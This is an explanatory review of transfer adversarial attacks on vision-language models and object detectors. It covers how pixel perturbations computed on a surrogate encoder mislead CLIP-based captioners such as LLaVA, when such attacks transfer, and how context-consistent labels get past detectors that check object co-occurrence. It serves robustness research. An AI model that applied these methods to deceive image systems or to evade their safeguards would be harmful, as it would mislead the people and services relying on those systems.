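# Language guidance in transfer attacks on vision-language models

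## What is a transfer attack on a vision-language model?

A vision-language model is a neural network that works with images and text together. It may match photographs to captions, name the objects in a scene, describe a picture or answer questions about it. Like other neural networks for vision, these models are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. These are changes an attacker makes to an image's pixels that are too small for a person to notice but cause the model to mislabel the image, miscaption it or answer a question about it incorrectly.

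A transfer attack does this without access to the internals of the model under attack. The attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model, which they can fully inspect, and then gives the perturbed image to the victim model. Many such attacks use only the image, even though the victim also processes text. Since 2022, several research groups have used language as well when computing the perturbation, hoping that it will then transfer to more models. Judging whether it does requires care, because the studies attack different models, define transfer differently and use different measures of success.

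### Two kinds of model

Image-text matching models judge how well a picture and a sentence fit each other. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best known, CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has a vision encoder, which turns an image into a vector of numbers called an embedding, and a text encoder, which does the same for a sentence. The two embeddings have the same number of entries, so one can compare a picture with a sentence by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

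Each training batch of N pairs gives N × N combinations of an image with a text, of which N are real and N² − N are wrong. Each training step raises the cosine similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of the wrong ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each batch held more than a billion wrong combinations. The finished model can classify images with no further training by embedding the name of every candidate class and picking the one whose embedding is closest to the image's. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, CLIP matched the accuracy of an earlier network, ResNet-50, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that ResNet-50 was trained on.

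Generative vision-language models generate text. Flamingo, LLaVA, BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 all connect a CLIP image encoder to a large language model, as Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) explain in *X-Transfer Attacks*. Either fine-tuning or a small bridging network aligns the visual features with the language model's text embeddings, and the language model then produces a caption or an answer. The language model receives only the encoder's features, not the pixels, so an encoder error carries through to every later stage.

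The shared encoder is probably the main reason these attacks transfer. *Robust CLIP* (2024) tested this fairly directly. Photographs altered using OpenFlamingo, an open version of Flamingo, also spoiled LLaVA's captions, and those altered using LLaVA spoiled OpenFlamingo's. The two systems have different language models and connecting parts, but both used CLIP's encoder. The attacks no longer transferred when the victim's encoder was hardened against such perturbations.

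### Budget, goal and access

An attack needs a limit on how much it changes the image, or the attacker could swap the image for another. The usual limit is the perturbation budget, ε, which is the most that any pixel value may change. This is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ is the perturbation and ‖δ‖∞, its L-infinity norm, is the size of the largest change to any single value. A colour image stores three values per pixel, each from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change all of them at once, each by up to ε.

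Budgets vary between studies, and a larger budget makes an attack easier. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used a budget of 8. *GAMA* (Aich, Ta and colleagues, 2022), which uses CLIP's text encoder to help train a network that produces perturbations, allowed 10. *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (Luo, Gu and colleagues, 2024) allowed 16 for CroPA, an attack meant to mislead a model whatever question a user asks. Zhao and colleagues also tried budgets from 2 to 64 and found that larger budgets kept degrading the image, while the effect on the model's answers levelled off.

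An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong output, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the output the attacker chose. Targeted attacks are much harder to transfer. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) showed that untargeted perturbations transferred readily between image classifiers, while targeted ones mostly failed to produce the chosen label, and proposed attacking several surrogates together to fix this. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) retested this method on newer networks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. Against a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, the method succeeded on 32.2% of images in untargeted attacks and 0.0% in targeted ones.

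The last condition is the attacker's access to the victim model. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture, parameters and gradients, while a black-box attacker has none of these. Black-box attackers may still be able to send the victim trial images and learn from its replies, but a strict transfer attack rules this out. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) specifies zero queries to the victim while the attacker computes the perturbation. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, add a grey-box case, in which the attacker knows one component, such as the vision encoder. This case is common because many models contain a public CLIP encoder, and it is easy to mistake for a black-box one. Huang and colleagues therefore kept their victims' encoders out of the surrogate pool. Aich and colleagues define black-box attacks more loosely, as those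 where either the model or the dataset differs from the attacker's own.

### One pixel through the attack

The standard way to find a perturbation is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) set out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The attacker first picks a loss, a number that rises as the surrogate's output gets worse. The gradient of the loss then gives, for every pixel value, the direction of change that would raise it. The attacker repeats one update:

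x(t+1) = Π [ x(t) + α · sign(∇L) ]

Here x(t) is the image after t steps and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The sign function keeps only the direction, plus or minus, and α is the step size. The projection Π moves any value outside the permitted range back to the nearest edge of that range.

If a pixel starts at 120 and the budget is 8, its value must stay between 112 and 128. With a step size of 3 and a gradient that stays positive, the first step gives 123 and the second 126. The third would give 129, which is out of range, so the projection sets the value to 128. If the gradient then turns negative, the next value is 125. The range is always based on the original 120, not the latest value, so more steps cannot move the pixel beyond it. In a targeted attack, the loss measures the distance from the chosen output, so the attacker subtracts the step instead of adding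 it.

Wang and colleagues use a step of 1.6, which would change a pixel value from 120 to 121.6, but an ordinary image file stores only whole numbers. They note that several studies test the unrounded image, and they recommend saving the image as a normal file before trying it on the victim model.

Every gradient in this procedure comes from the surrogate, so an attack that succeeds on the surrogate may still fail on other models. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the basic iterative attack misled its ResNet-50 surrogate on 99.6% of images. The same images misled VGG-16, another convolutional network, 36.5% of the time and a vision transformer 7.5% of the time. A better way of computing the gradient, which used no text, raised the vision transformer figure to 46.3%. Any claimed benefit from language needs to be compared with gains of that size.

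### Transfer to what?

Four different tests go by the name of transfer.

- **Across models.** The victim is a different network. *Revisiting CroPA* (2025), a reproduction study, separates transfer within a family from transfer across architectures. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP have similar vision encoders and different language models; BLIP-2 and Flamingo differ in nearly everything.
- **Across datasets.** The perturbation has to work on images from a collection the attacker did not use. This only makes sense for an attack that is not tailored to one picture, such as a trained generator or a universal perturbation, a single pattern that the attacker adds to every image.
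- **Across tasks.** One altered image should spoil captions, answers and labels alike. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) gives examples in which the altered image changes an object's identity consistently over four tasks, including captioning and the labelling of image regions.
- **Across prompts.** The model and the image stay the same and only the question changes.

Success on one transfer test is weak evidence of success on another. Luo and colleagues designed CroPA for transfer across prompts, but when they tried its images on models with a clearly different architecture, the success rate was close to zero. Between BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, it was about 10%. The plain cross-prompt test uses the same model as surrogate and victim, so a high score there is not evidence of a transfer attack in the usual sense.

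Huang and colleagues tried to achieve all but the last of these at once. They used a pool of 64 CLIP encoders to compute one universal perturbation, with a budget of 12, and applied it to every image. On average, it removed 75.6% of the classification accuracy of nine unseen CLIP encoders. Its effect on other models varied widely. It cut BLIP-2's caption score on the MS-COCO photographs by 64.1% and LLaVA's by 29.6%, but MiniGPT-4's accuracy on one question-answering set by only 4.0%. These figures come from the untargeted version, which used no text.

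### Three measures that do not share a scale

Studies of classifiers often report accuracy after the attack, where a lower number means a stronger attack. This number is only informative alongside the accuracy on clean images. In the experiments by Aich and colleagues, the average clean accuracy was 73.83% for six ImageNet classifiers and 89.60% for a mixed group of other classifiers, so an accuracy of 50% after the attack would mean a loss of about 24 points for the ImageNet classifiers and about 40 for the mixed group. Studies also need different scores for classifiers that list several objects, classifiers that give a single label, and object detectors.

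A higher attack success rate, by contrast, means a stronger attack, but studies define the rate differently. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, calculate it over only the altered images that mislead the surrogate. Wang and colleagues calculate it over all altered images. Huang and colleagues use the relative drop in the task's score.

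An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose a victim labels 74 of 100 clean images correctly, and 20 after the attack. Suppose also that 90 of the altered images mislead the surrogate, and that the victim mislabels 76 of those 90.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after attack (Aich and colleagues) | 20 / 100 | 20% |
| Errors among all altered images (Wang and colleagues) | 80 / 100 | 80% |
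| Relative fall in the score (Huang and colleagues) | (74 − 20) / 74 | 73% |
| Errors among images that mislead the surrogate (Gu and colleagues) | 76 / 90 | 84% |

The attack is the same in every row. In the second row, up to 26 of the 80 errors may have existed before the attack, unless the researchers first discard the images that the victim model already gets wrong.

Success is harder to judge when the model outputs free text, because a caption is rarely just right or wrong. Luo and colleagues use a strict test for targeted attacks, counting a success only if the output matches the target text exactly. For untargeted attacks, they count any output that differs from the one for the clean image. This test is lenient because, taken literally, it would count a harmless rewording as a success.

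CLIP similarity to a target text measures how close an attack came to its target, without a yes-or-no decision on whether it succeeded. Zhao and colleagues embed the victim's answer and the attacker's target sentence with a CLIP text encoder and report their similarity, so a higher score means a stronger attack. For the captioning model BLIP, answers to clean images, which were unrelated to the target, already scored between 0.344 and 0.499, depending on the CLIP encoder. A score of 0.5 after an attack is therefore a large improvement under one encoder and almost none under another. *MAA* (2025) uses the name "CLIP score" for a different measure, the similarity between the victim's answers to the altered and clean images, where a lower score means a stronger attack.

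None of these numbers can be converted into another without the underlying counts or answers. Two attacks can be compared safely only if they were tested in the same study with the same victim, budget and measure. Even these published rankings may be unreliable. When Wang and colleagues reran existing attacks under common settings, some failed to beat the older baselines.

### Where language can enter

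Language can enter an attack at three points. The most direct is the objective, the loss that the gradient steps follow. An attacker who uses CLIP as the surrogate can pull the image's embedding towards the embedding of a sentence or push it away from one, which is called text guidance. The alternative, feature distortion, uses no text and moves the image's features away from those of the clean image.

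Language also enters the attack through the prompt. A generative surrogate needs a question or instruction to produce output, so the attacker has to choose one to compute a gradient. A perturbation fitted to one prompt may fail on another, so CroPA adjusts the prompts as well as the image during optimisation.

Lastly, an attacker can use knowledge of which classes occur together. For example, cars appear with bicycles more often than with sofas. GAMA takes this knowledge from a co-occurrence matrix, a table of the object pairs that appear together in a dataset's images, and writes its text prompts from those pairs. The table comes from image labels, so an attack could use it without a text encoder. A gain from scene knowledge is therefore not necessarily a gain from language.

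## How does feature distortion work, and where does it stop transferring?

Feature distortion is the text-free baseline that a language-guided attack has to beat. The attacker records the surrogate model's features for the clean image at one layer, then changes the pixels until that layer's features no longer resemble the recorded ones. The loss also needs no labels.

### The objective, worked in two dimensions

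Let f(x) be the features that the surrogate computes at the chosen layer for a clean image x, and let δ be the perturbation. The attacker solves:

minimise cos( f(x + δ), f(x) ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The cosine of two vectors a and b is a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), their dot product divided by the product of their lengths.

Two-entry features are enough to show how this works, though real ones have hundreds or thousands of entries. Suppose the clean features are (3, 4), a vector of length 5. A perturbation that moves them to (4, 3) gives a cosine of (3×4 + 4×3) / 25 = 0.96, so their direction has barely changed. Moving them to (5, 0) lowers the cosine to 0.6, and moving them to (4, −3) lowers it to 0. Doubling the clean features to (6, 8) leaves the cosine at 1, but an attacker who used Euclidean distance would count it as more progress than (5, 0) because it is further from the starting point.

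The cosine is highest when the two vectors coincide, so at the clean image the gradient is zero and gives no direction to follow. Adding a little random noise at the start avoids this, but the noise also affects where the features end up. If it had pushed them the other way from (3, 4), the attack would have moved them toward (−4, 3), which also has a cosine of 0. The loss is the same at (4, −3) and (−4, 3), although a model might label one as a cat and the other as a lorry.

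### Why attackers chose the middle layers

Feature distortion comes from attacks on image classifiers, where the main question was which layer to disturb. A classifier's last layer depends on its own list of classes, so a perturbation fitted to that layer may have little effect on a victim model with different classes. Early layers seem safer. *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models* (2020) compared the average feature maps of several classifiers and found that they were most alike in the first layers and grew less alike with depth, so its method attacks the first layer. But early layers mostly respond to edges and colours, and disturbing those need not change which object the later layers detect. Middle layers are a compromise between the early layers and the last one.

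In *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (2021), Nakka and Salzmann based a generative attack on this compromise, which later papers call TAP or LTP. A generative attack trains a network once to produce perturbations for any image, instead of optimising a perturbation for each image separately. Nakka and Salzmann trained their network to push the middle-layer features of clean and perturbed images apart, reasoning that different architectures, datasets and tasks share such features.

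Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) used the cosine objective above in *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (BIA). They trained a generator on about 1.2 million ImageNet images, with a budget of 10 and an ImageNet classifier as the surrogate. When the surrogate was VGG-16, the loss used the output of its third pooling layer. They argued that a loss on the final layer overfits to ImageNet, while intermediate layers "presumably" extract general features that other models share. They used the generator to perturb images from seven other datasets and tested the results on classifiers for those datasets. Training used no images from these datasets, and the attack sent no queries to the victim classifiers.

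On three collections of birds, cars and aircraft, BIA's generator, trained against VGG-16, cut average accuracy from 90.85% to 51.07%. On four collections with broader classes, it cut average accuracy from 85.42% to 59.94%, while CDA, an earlier generative attack that uses a loss on the surrogate's class predictions, cut it to 65.97%. This supports the case for middle layers, but the advantage depended on the surrogate. With DenseNet-169 as the surrogate, CDA was slightly stronger on the same four collections, cutting average accuracy to 65.14%, compared with 66.73% for BIA. Transfer was also poor on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, where accuracy fell only from 96.03% to 90.44%.

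Zhang and colleagues improved the method in two ways, neither of which uses text. They randomly shifted the brightness and contrast statistics during training to imitate unfamiliar datasets, which lowered the 59.94% figure to 57.30%. They also gave more weight to the image regions where the surrogate's feature maps agree, which lowered the 51.07% figure to 40.65%.

### VT-Attack and its three terms

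For vision-language models, attackers switched from distorting features in the middle of the network to distorting the output of the vision encoder. A CLIP-style encoder cuts the image into patches and produces one vector for each, called a patch token. It also produces a class token, which summarises the whole image. CLIP compares the class token with text, but models such as LLaVA usually pass the patch tokens to the language model.

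VT-Attack, from Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Break the Visual Perception*, adds together three losses computed on this output.

- **Feature term.** This pushes each patch token away from its own clean value.
- **Relation term.** Patches that show the same object or region tend to have similar tokens. The attack groups the clean tokens into clusters and pushes each token away from the centre of its cluster. Suppose a token is at (1, 0) and its cluster's centre is at (2, 0). Under squared distance, the feature term gives the same credit for moving the token to (2, 0) as for moving it to (0, 0). The relation term gives no credit for (2, 0), because the token would then be at the centre of its cluster.
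- **Semantics term.** This lowers the similarity between the class token and the CLIP embedding of a caption for the image. It is a form of text guidance, so VT-Attack as a whole is not text-free.

Wang, Cao and colleagues tested the terms separately and together on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 8. They scored each victim's caption by its CLIP similarity to the clean image, so a lower score means a stronger attack. For the seven victims whose image encoder has a matching text encoder, the average score on clean images was 31.5. The semantics term alone lowered it to 20.6, the feature term to 19.9 and the relation term to 19.7. The feature and relation terms together gave 19.4, and all three gave 19.2. Adding text therefore accounted for about 0.25 points of a total fall of about 12, and it made the attack slightly weaker on two of the seven models, OpenFlamingo and InstructBLIP.

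A manual check of the answers from one victim model, Otter, gave similar results. On simple questions about image content, such as whether there is a pen in the picture, the semantics term succeeded 31.5% of the time and the feature term 69.8%. Adding the semantics term to the other two raised success on captions from 89.8% to 91.4% but lowered it on these simple questions from 72.3% to 71.5%. However, the semantics term's success rate held steady on images with many objects, while the rates for the feature and relation terms fell.

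This test does not isolate the effect of language, because the terms differ in both their use of text and the tokens they act on. The semantics term acts on the class token, while the other two act on the patch tokens. The semantics term also needs a text encoder that matches the vision encoder, so Wang, Cao and colleagues could not use it on mPLUG-Owl2, whose vision encoder has none.

The same altered images worked on LLaVA, Otter, LLaMA-Adapter-v2 and OpenFlamingo, which connect CLIP's encoder to their language models in different ways. A second set, made on the EVA-CLIP encoder, worked on BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP. In every case the attacker had the victim model's vision encoder, so this is grey-box transfer.

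### VEAttack: only the encoder, only the image

*VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) drops the text and the extra terms, and minimises only the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed patch tokens. The attack needs the vision encoder's weights and the image, and the same altered image can be used for every task.

They gave two mathematical arguments for this design. The first concerns the linear layer that connects LLaVA's encoder to its language model. If this layer never reduces a change in the encoder's features to zero, every such change must reach the language model. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the layer's smallest singular value, which is the smallest factor by which it can scale a change, is about 0.597, so any change keeps at least about 60% of its magnitude.

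The second argument is about which token to attack. In a simplified encoder with one attention layer and almost uniform attention, a disturbance aimed at the class token shrinks to at most about 3/√n of its size when it reaches the patch tokens, where n is the number of patches. With 256 patches, that is about 19%.

Mei and colleagues found the same in an experiment on LLaVA. They scored its captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches ones that people wrote. LLaVA scored 115.5 on clean COCO photographs. With a budget of only 2, attacking the class token lowered the score to 43.6, while attacking the patch tokens lowered it to 10.8. Attacking both at once lowered it to 22.0, a weaker result than attacking only the patch tokens. These attacks used no text, so the choice of token may partly explain why VT-Attack's semantics term is weak.

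The choice of loss mattered just as much. With the same target and budget, the score after the attack was 46.9 using Euclidean distance and 70.0 using KL divergence, which compares the features as if they were probability distributions. VT-Attack uses one of these two kinds of loss.

For the main results, Mei and colleagues averaged over OpenFlamingo and two sizes of LLaVA, with a budget of 4.

| Test | Clean | VT-Attack | VEAttack |
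|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions (CIDEr) | 104.8 | 18.0 | 5.8 |
| TextVQA, questions about text in images (accuracy, %) | 33.3 | 10.2 | 8.1 |
| VQAv2, general questions (accuracy, %) | 66.2 | 26.5 | 36.3 |

The paper highlights falls of 94.5% on COCO and 75.7% on TextVQA. On VQAv2, the fall was 45.2%, smaller than the one VT-Attack caused. Mei and colleagues suggest that the language model relies more on the question and less on the image in this task. In LLaVA, the answer's average attention to the instruction was 0.47 for VQAv2 and 0.35 for captions.

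Adding the language model's internal states to the attack's objective increased the run time from about 50 minutes to more than three hours. It lowered LLaVA's score on Flickr30k, another caption dataset, a little further, from 6.3 to 5.4, but made the attack very slightly weaker on COCO. Using the language model seems to add little once the attack has disturbed the encoder's output.

### Where transfer stops

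In the VEAttack results so far, every victim model contained the surrogate encoder. When Mei and colleagues computed the perturbations on standard CLIP and tested them on victims with other encoders, the attack was much weaker, even with larger budgets.

With a perturbation budget of 8, adversarial images made on standard CLIP lowered LLaVA's caption score from 115.5 to 3.7. When LLaVA's encoder was replaced with FARE, the hardened version of CLIP from *Robust CLIP*, the same attack only lowered the score from 102.4 to 100.4, even though FARE has CLIP's architecture and was trained starting from CLIP's weights. With a budget of 16, perturbations made on CLIP lowered MiniGPT-4's score from 96.7 to 55.2, but lowered mPLUG-Owl2's only from 132.3 to 124.9 and Qwen-VL's only from 138.5 to 131.2.

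The attack transferred even less well in the other direction. Mei and colleagues used the encoders of mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL as surrogates, again with a budget of 16, and tested captioning on 1,000 COCO photographs. Each attack ruined the captions of the model it was made on, cutting scores to 9.1 for mPLUG-Owl2 and 19.3 for Qwen-VL. Other models scored close to their clean levels. On images made with mPLUG-Owl2, Qwen-VL scored 131.8 and LLaVA 114.5. On images made with Qwen-VL, mPLUG-Owl2 scored 128.3 and LLaVA 119.4. The last score is above LLaVA's usual clean score, which was measured on a different sample of photographs. VT-Attack failed in the same way.

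Mei and colleagues think that large models' encoders become specialised as they train further, so a perturbation fitted to one of them exploits features that the others lack. Their evidence is a two-dimensional plot in which patch tokens from the three encoders form separate clusters. This is weak support, because separately trained encoders need not use the same coordinates, and two could appear far apart on such a plot even if attacks transferred well between them. Size is another possible cause, which the experiment does not separate from specialisation. Whatever the cause, the result is discouraging for attacks that use a public encoder against versions of it fine-tuned for other tasks.

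Attacks transferred much better from FARE, a hardened surrogate. Images made on it lowered the score of ordinary LLaVA to 38.7 with a budget of 8. With a budget of 16, they lowered MiniGPT-4 to 8.9, mPLUG-Owl2 to 88.0 and Qwen-VL to 101.4. Mei and colleagues explain that FARE resists small, superficial changes, so the attacker has to disturb its features more deeply, and this disturbance carries over to other encoders.

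### Same language model, different encoder

These experiments don't show how much the language model contributes to transfer, because the victims often differ in both encoder and language model. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) built four versions of LLaVA that differed only in the encoder: standard CLIP, FARE, and two large hardened encoders, AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G. They computed perturbations on each version and tested them on all four.

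Their attack follows gradients through the whole system, including the language model, to make the correct captions less likely, so it is not pure feature distortion. If sharing a language model helped transfer, the effect should appear with this attack. The table gives the caption scores on COCO with a budget of 8, rounded to whole numbers.

| Perturbation computed on | Tried on CLIP | Tried on FARE | Tried on AdvXL-H | Tried on AdvXL-G |
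|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 126 | 118 | 108 | 110 |
| CLIP | 2 | 114 | 108 | 110 |
| FARE | 45 | 19 | 105 | 105 |
| AdvXL-H | 112 | 97 | 44 | 95 |
| AdvXL-G | 114 | 100 | 93 | 47 |

The perturbations made on CLIP destroyed the captions of the version with CLIP but had almost no effect on the other three. Conversely, VT-Attack's images kept working when the encoder stayed the same and the language model changed. Together, these results are good evidence that transfer depends mainly on the encoder. However, Malik and colleagues fine-tuned each version in full, so the four language models started out identical but had different weights by the time of the attacks.

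Malik and colleagues also conclude that transfer is strong within a family of encoders, but their numbers support this less well. FARE is a fine-tuned CLIP. Perturbations made on FARE cut the CLIP version's score by 65%, but those made on CLIP cut the FARE version's score by only 3%. Perturbations transferred between AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G cut scores by about 14% in each direction. Those made on AdvXL-H cut the FARE version's score by more, 18%, even though FARE is outside its family. Each encoder's resistance to attack seems to matter at least as much as its family.

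### What text would have to change

The victim model receives only the altered image and whatever its user types, not the attacker's text. If the encoder determines transfer, language can help only by changing which image features the perturbation disturbs. In the two-dimensional example, feature distortion treats (4, −3) and (−4, 3) as equally good, but a text embedding could favour (4, −3). This would improve transfer only if the favoured direction also mattered to the victim's encoder.

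That is plausible for encoders trained on captions, since they all have to distinguish images by what the captions mention. But a CLIP text embedding is still a vector in CLIP's own coordinates, and the experiments with Qwen-VL and mPLUG-Owl2 show that a perturbation fitted to one encoder can have little effect on another.

There are also simpler ways than text guidance to change which features an attack disturbs, such as switching the surrogate model. Mei and colleagues tested VEAttack on ALBEF, an image-text matching model with a different encoder, and measured how often the correct caption stopped being the top match. With the same text-free loss, using FARE instead of CLIP as the surrogate raised this rate from 16.58% to 35.35%.

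## Do models rely on which objects usually appear together?

Text can steer an attack in a particular direction in feature space, but the attacker still has to choose that direction. One way to choose is to consider which objects usually appear together. If a model uses the rest of a scene to recognise each object, an attack that changes several objects so that they still fit together should mislead it more easily than one that leaves a single object out of place. Researchers have tested this directly on object detectors, which locate and name the objects in a photograph. For generative vision-language models, most of the evidence comes from mistakes on unaltered photographs.

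### Four ways to record co-occurrence

A co-occurrence matrix has a row and a column for every object class, and its entries can hold any of four quantities. Suppose a dataset has eight photographs. One shows a person, a bicycle and a car, two show a person and a bicycle, one shows a bicycle and a car, two show a person and a sofa, one shows only a person, and one shows only a sofa. People appear in six photographs, bicycles in four, sofas in three and cars in two.

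The binary form records only whether two classes ever appear together, and the count form records how often they do. Conditional probability divides the count by the number of photographs that contain the first class. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the pair's frequency with what chance would give:

PMI(a, b) = log₂ [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

Bicycles and cars appear together in 2/8 of the photographs. If they appeared independently, they would appear together in 4/8 × 2/8 = 1/8. The ratio is 2, so the PMI is log₂ 2 = 1.

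| First class, second class | Binary | Count | Probability of the second given the first | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle, person | 1 | 3 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0 |
| Bicycle, car | 1 | 2 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 1 |
| Car, bicycle | 1 | 2 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 1 |
| Person, sofa | 1 | 2 | 2/6 = 0.33 | −0.17 |
| Bicycle, sofa | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The choice of form affects which object is most strongly associated with a bicycle. It is a person by conditional probability and a car by PMI. People appear in most of the photographs, with or without bicycles, so their PMI with bicycles is 0. But PMI exaggerates how strongly rare objects are associated. If two classes each appeared in only one of the eight photographs, and it was the same one, their PMI would be 3. The binary form treats a pair that appears together in one photograph the same as a pair that appears together in a thousand.

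### Changing the rest of the scene

In *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*, Cai, Xie and colleagues (2022) tried to make detectors give one object a chosen wrong label, such as "table" for a bird. Their attack also changes the labels of other objects, called helper objects, to ones that fit with the wrong label. It chooses these labels using a context graph, which has a node for each class. The edge between two classes stores the probability of one appearing given the other, along with the usual distance between such objects and their usual sizes. To get the probabilities, they divide each count in a co-occurrence matrix by the total of its row, so each row adds up to 1.

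For the bird, the attack works as follows:

1. The attacker looks up the row for "table", the target label. "Chair" has a probability of 0.46 in this row.
2. The attacker draws helper labels at random according to these probabilities and gives them to objects already in the photograph. A second bird might become a chair.
3. If the photograph has too few objects, the attacker adds a phantom one, which the detector should report although nothing is there. The graph supplies its average distance and size.
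4. Gradient steps on two surrogate detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, push their output towards this plan.
5. The attacker tries the image on the victim detector. If the bird is still not a table, the attacker adds another helper, up to five in all.

The last step sends two to six queries to the victim, so this is not a strict transfer attack, although it uses the replies only to decide when to stop.

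Cai and colleagues tested the attack on six victim detectors, using 500 photographs from COCO and 500 from PASCAL VOC, an older collection with 20 object classes. Each photograph contained two to six objects. They also ran a control with random labels and positions for the helpers. The table averages the published success rates over the six victims.

| Dataset and budget | No helpers | Random helpers | Helpers chosen by context |
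|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, 10 | 17.6% | 26.7% | 29.2% |
| VOC, 20 | 28.9% | 40.3% | 45.7% |
| VOC, 30 | 34.5% | 45.8% | 51.0% |
| COCO, 10 | 10.5% | 13.9% | 17.6% |
| COCO, 20 | 18.6% | 27.9% | 30.4% |
| COCO, 30 | 21.8% | 31.4% | 34.9% |

Choosing helpers by context raised the overall average from 22.0% to 34.8%, and the paper emphasises this improvement of about 13 points. But random helpers raised the average to 31.0%, so about 70% of the improvement required no knowledge of context. Some of that may come from extra attempts, since the attack without helpers has only one plan to try.

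The remaining 3.8 points are fairly consistent, since helpers chosen by context beat random ones in 34 of the 36 combinations of victim, dataset and budget. But the control randomised positions as well as labels, so these points reflect the usual layout of a scene as well as co-occurrence. None of them come from language, because the attack uses class labels and no text encoder.

Knowledge of which objects appear together seems to carry over between datasets. For the 20 classes that VOC and COCO share, the corresponding rows of their matrices had an average correlation of 0.90. An attacker may therefore not need the victim's training data to build the graph.

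### Detectors that check context

Some detectors explicitly check context and treat an unlikely combination of objects as a sign of an attack. *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (Cai, Rane and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack designed for these detectors. The attacker has only one attempt and receives no feedback from the victim model.

Their check uses the binary form. A list of detected objects passes only if every pair in it has appeared together in the training data. With the eight photographs above, a person, a bicycle and a car would pass, but a person, a bicycle and a sofa would fail because no photograph has both a bicycle and a sofa. A stricter version requires each pair to have appeared together at least a set number of times.

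To pass the check, the attacker changes the other objects to labels that co-occur with the target label. Some changes are easier to make than others, so the attacker first measures, on the surrogate, how often an object of each class can be turned into each other class. For each object, the attack then picks the co-occurring label with the highest success rate. As published, the algorithm compares each new label only with the target label. If the target were "person", it could choose both "bicycle" and "sofa", and the list would fail because those two don't co-occur.

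On VOC photographs with a budget of 20, an attack that gave every object a random label succeeded 27.6% of the time, averaged over three victim models. Labels that fitted the context raised this to 47.0%, and using the measured success rates raised it to 49.6%. On COCO, the three figures were 22.0%, 29.2% and 31.3%.

These gaps are larger than the 3.8 points for helpers in the earlier study, but here an attack counts as successful only if it also passes the context check. Random labels often fail the check even when the perturbation works. On the surrogate, the random-label attack succeeded 35.2% of the time with a budget of 20 and 34.0% with a budget of 50, while context-consistent labels reached 87.4% and 90.0%. A larger budget should make mislabelling easier, so the check probably held the random labels back. The study is good evidence that consistent labels get past a context check, but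 much weaker evidence that they make the perturbation itself transfer better.

The attacker also had an advantage, because both sides used the same co-occurrence data. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that this is rare in practice.

### Plausible objects that are not there

Vision-language models can learn which objects usually appear together from their training captions. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) measured the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of word pairs in CLIP training captions, which is high when two words appear together more often than chance would predict. It then tested CLIP models on synthetic images that combined the same concepts. Accuracy rose with PMI (correlation 0.97) and differed by 14% between the top and bottom 5% of images by PMI. This matters for transfer because many generative models use CLIP's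 vision encoder.

Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) built the HalluScope benchmark in *When Prompts Override Vision* to find out why generative models report objects that are not in the picture, an error known as object hallucination. To find objects that were plausible in a scene but absent from it, they added up each candidate's pointwise mutual information (PMI) with every object in the photograph, counting negative values as zero, and chose the highest-scoring absent candidate.

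For a photograph of a person and a bicycle, a car scores 1 for the bicycle and 0 for the person in the small dataset above, a total of 1. A sofa scores 0 for both, so the question would be about a car. In a real example, the photograph showed a baseball player with a bat. The method selected a baseball cap, while the absent object chosen at random was a statue.

Each photograph came with four questions. Three asked whether an object was in the picture, once for an object that was present, once for a random absent one and once for the plausible absent one. The fourth assumed the plausible object was present, for example by asking what logo was on the baseball cap, and an answer counted as correct if it did not accept that assumption. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 3,000 photographs whose candidate objects came from COCO's labels.

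| Model | Present | Random, absent | Plausible, absent | Plausible, taken for granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6 | 94.1 | 64.9 | 41.6 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5 | 85.6 | 61.2 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5 | 97.9 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0 | 97.2 | 81.5 | 64.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8 | 91.1 | 54.6 | 6.3 |

The fairest comparison is between the two kinds of absent object, because the correct answer is "no" for both. Accuracy was 11 to 37 points lower for plausible objects. The wording of the question had a larger effect in most models. LLaVA's accuracy, for example, fell by a further 48 points when the question assumed the object was present.

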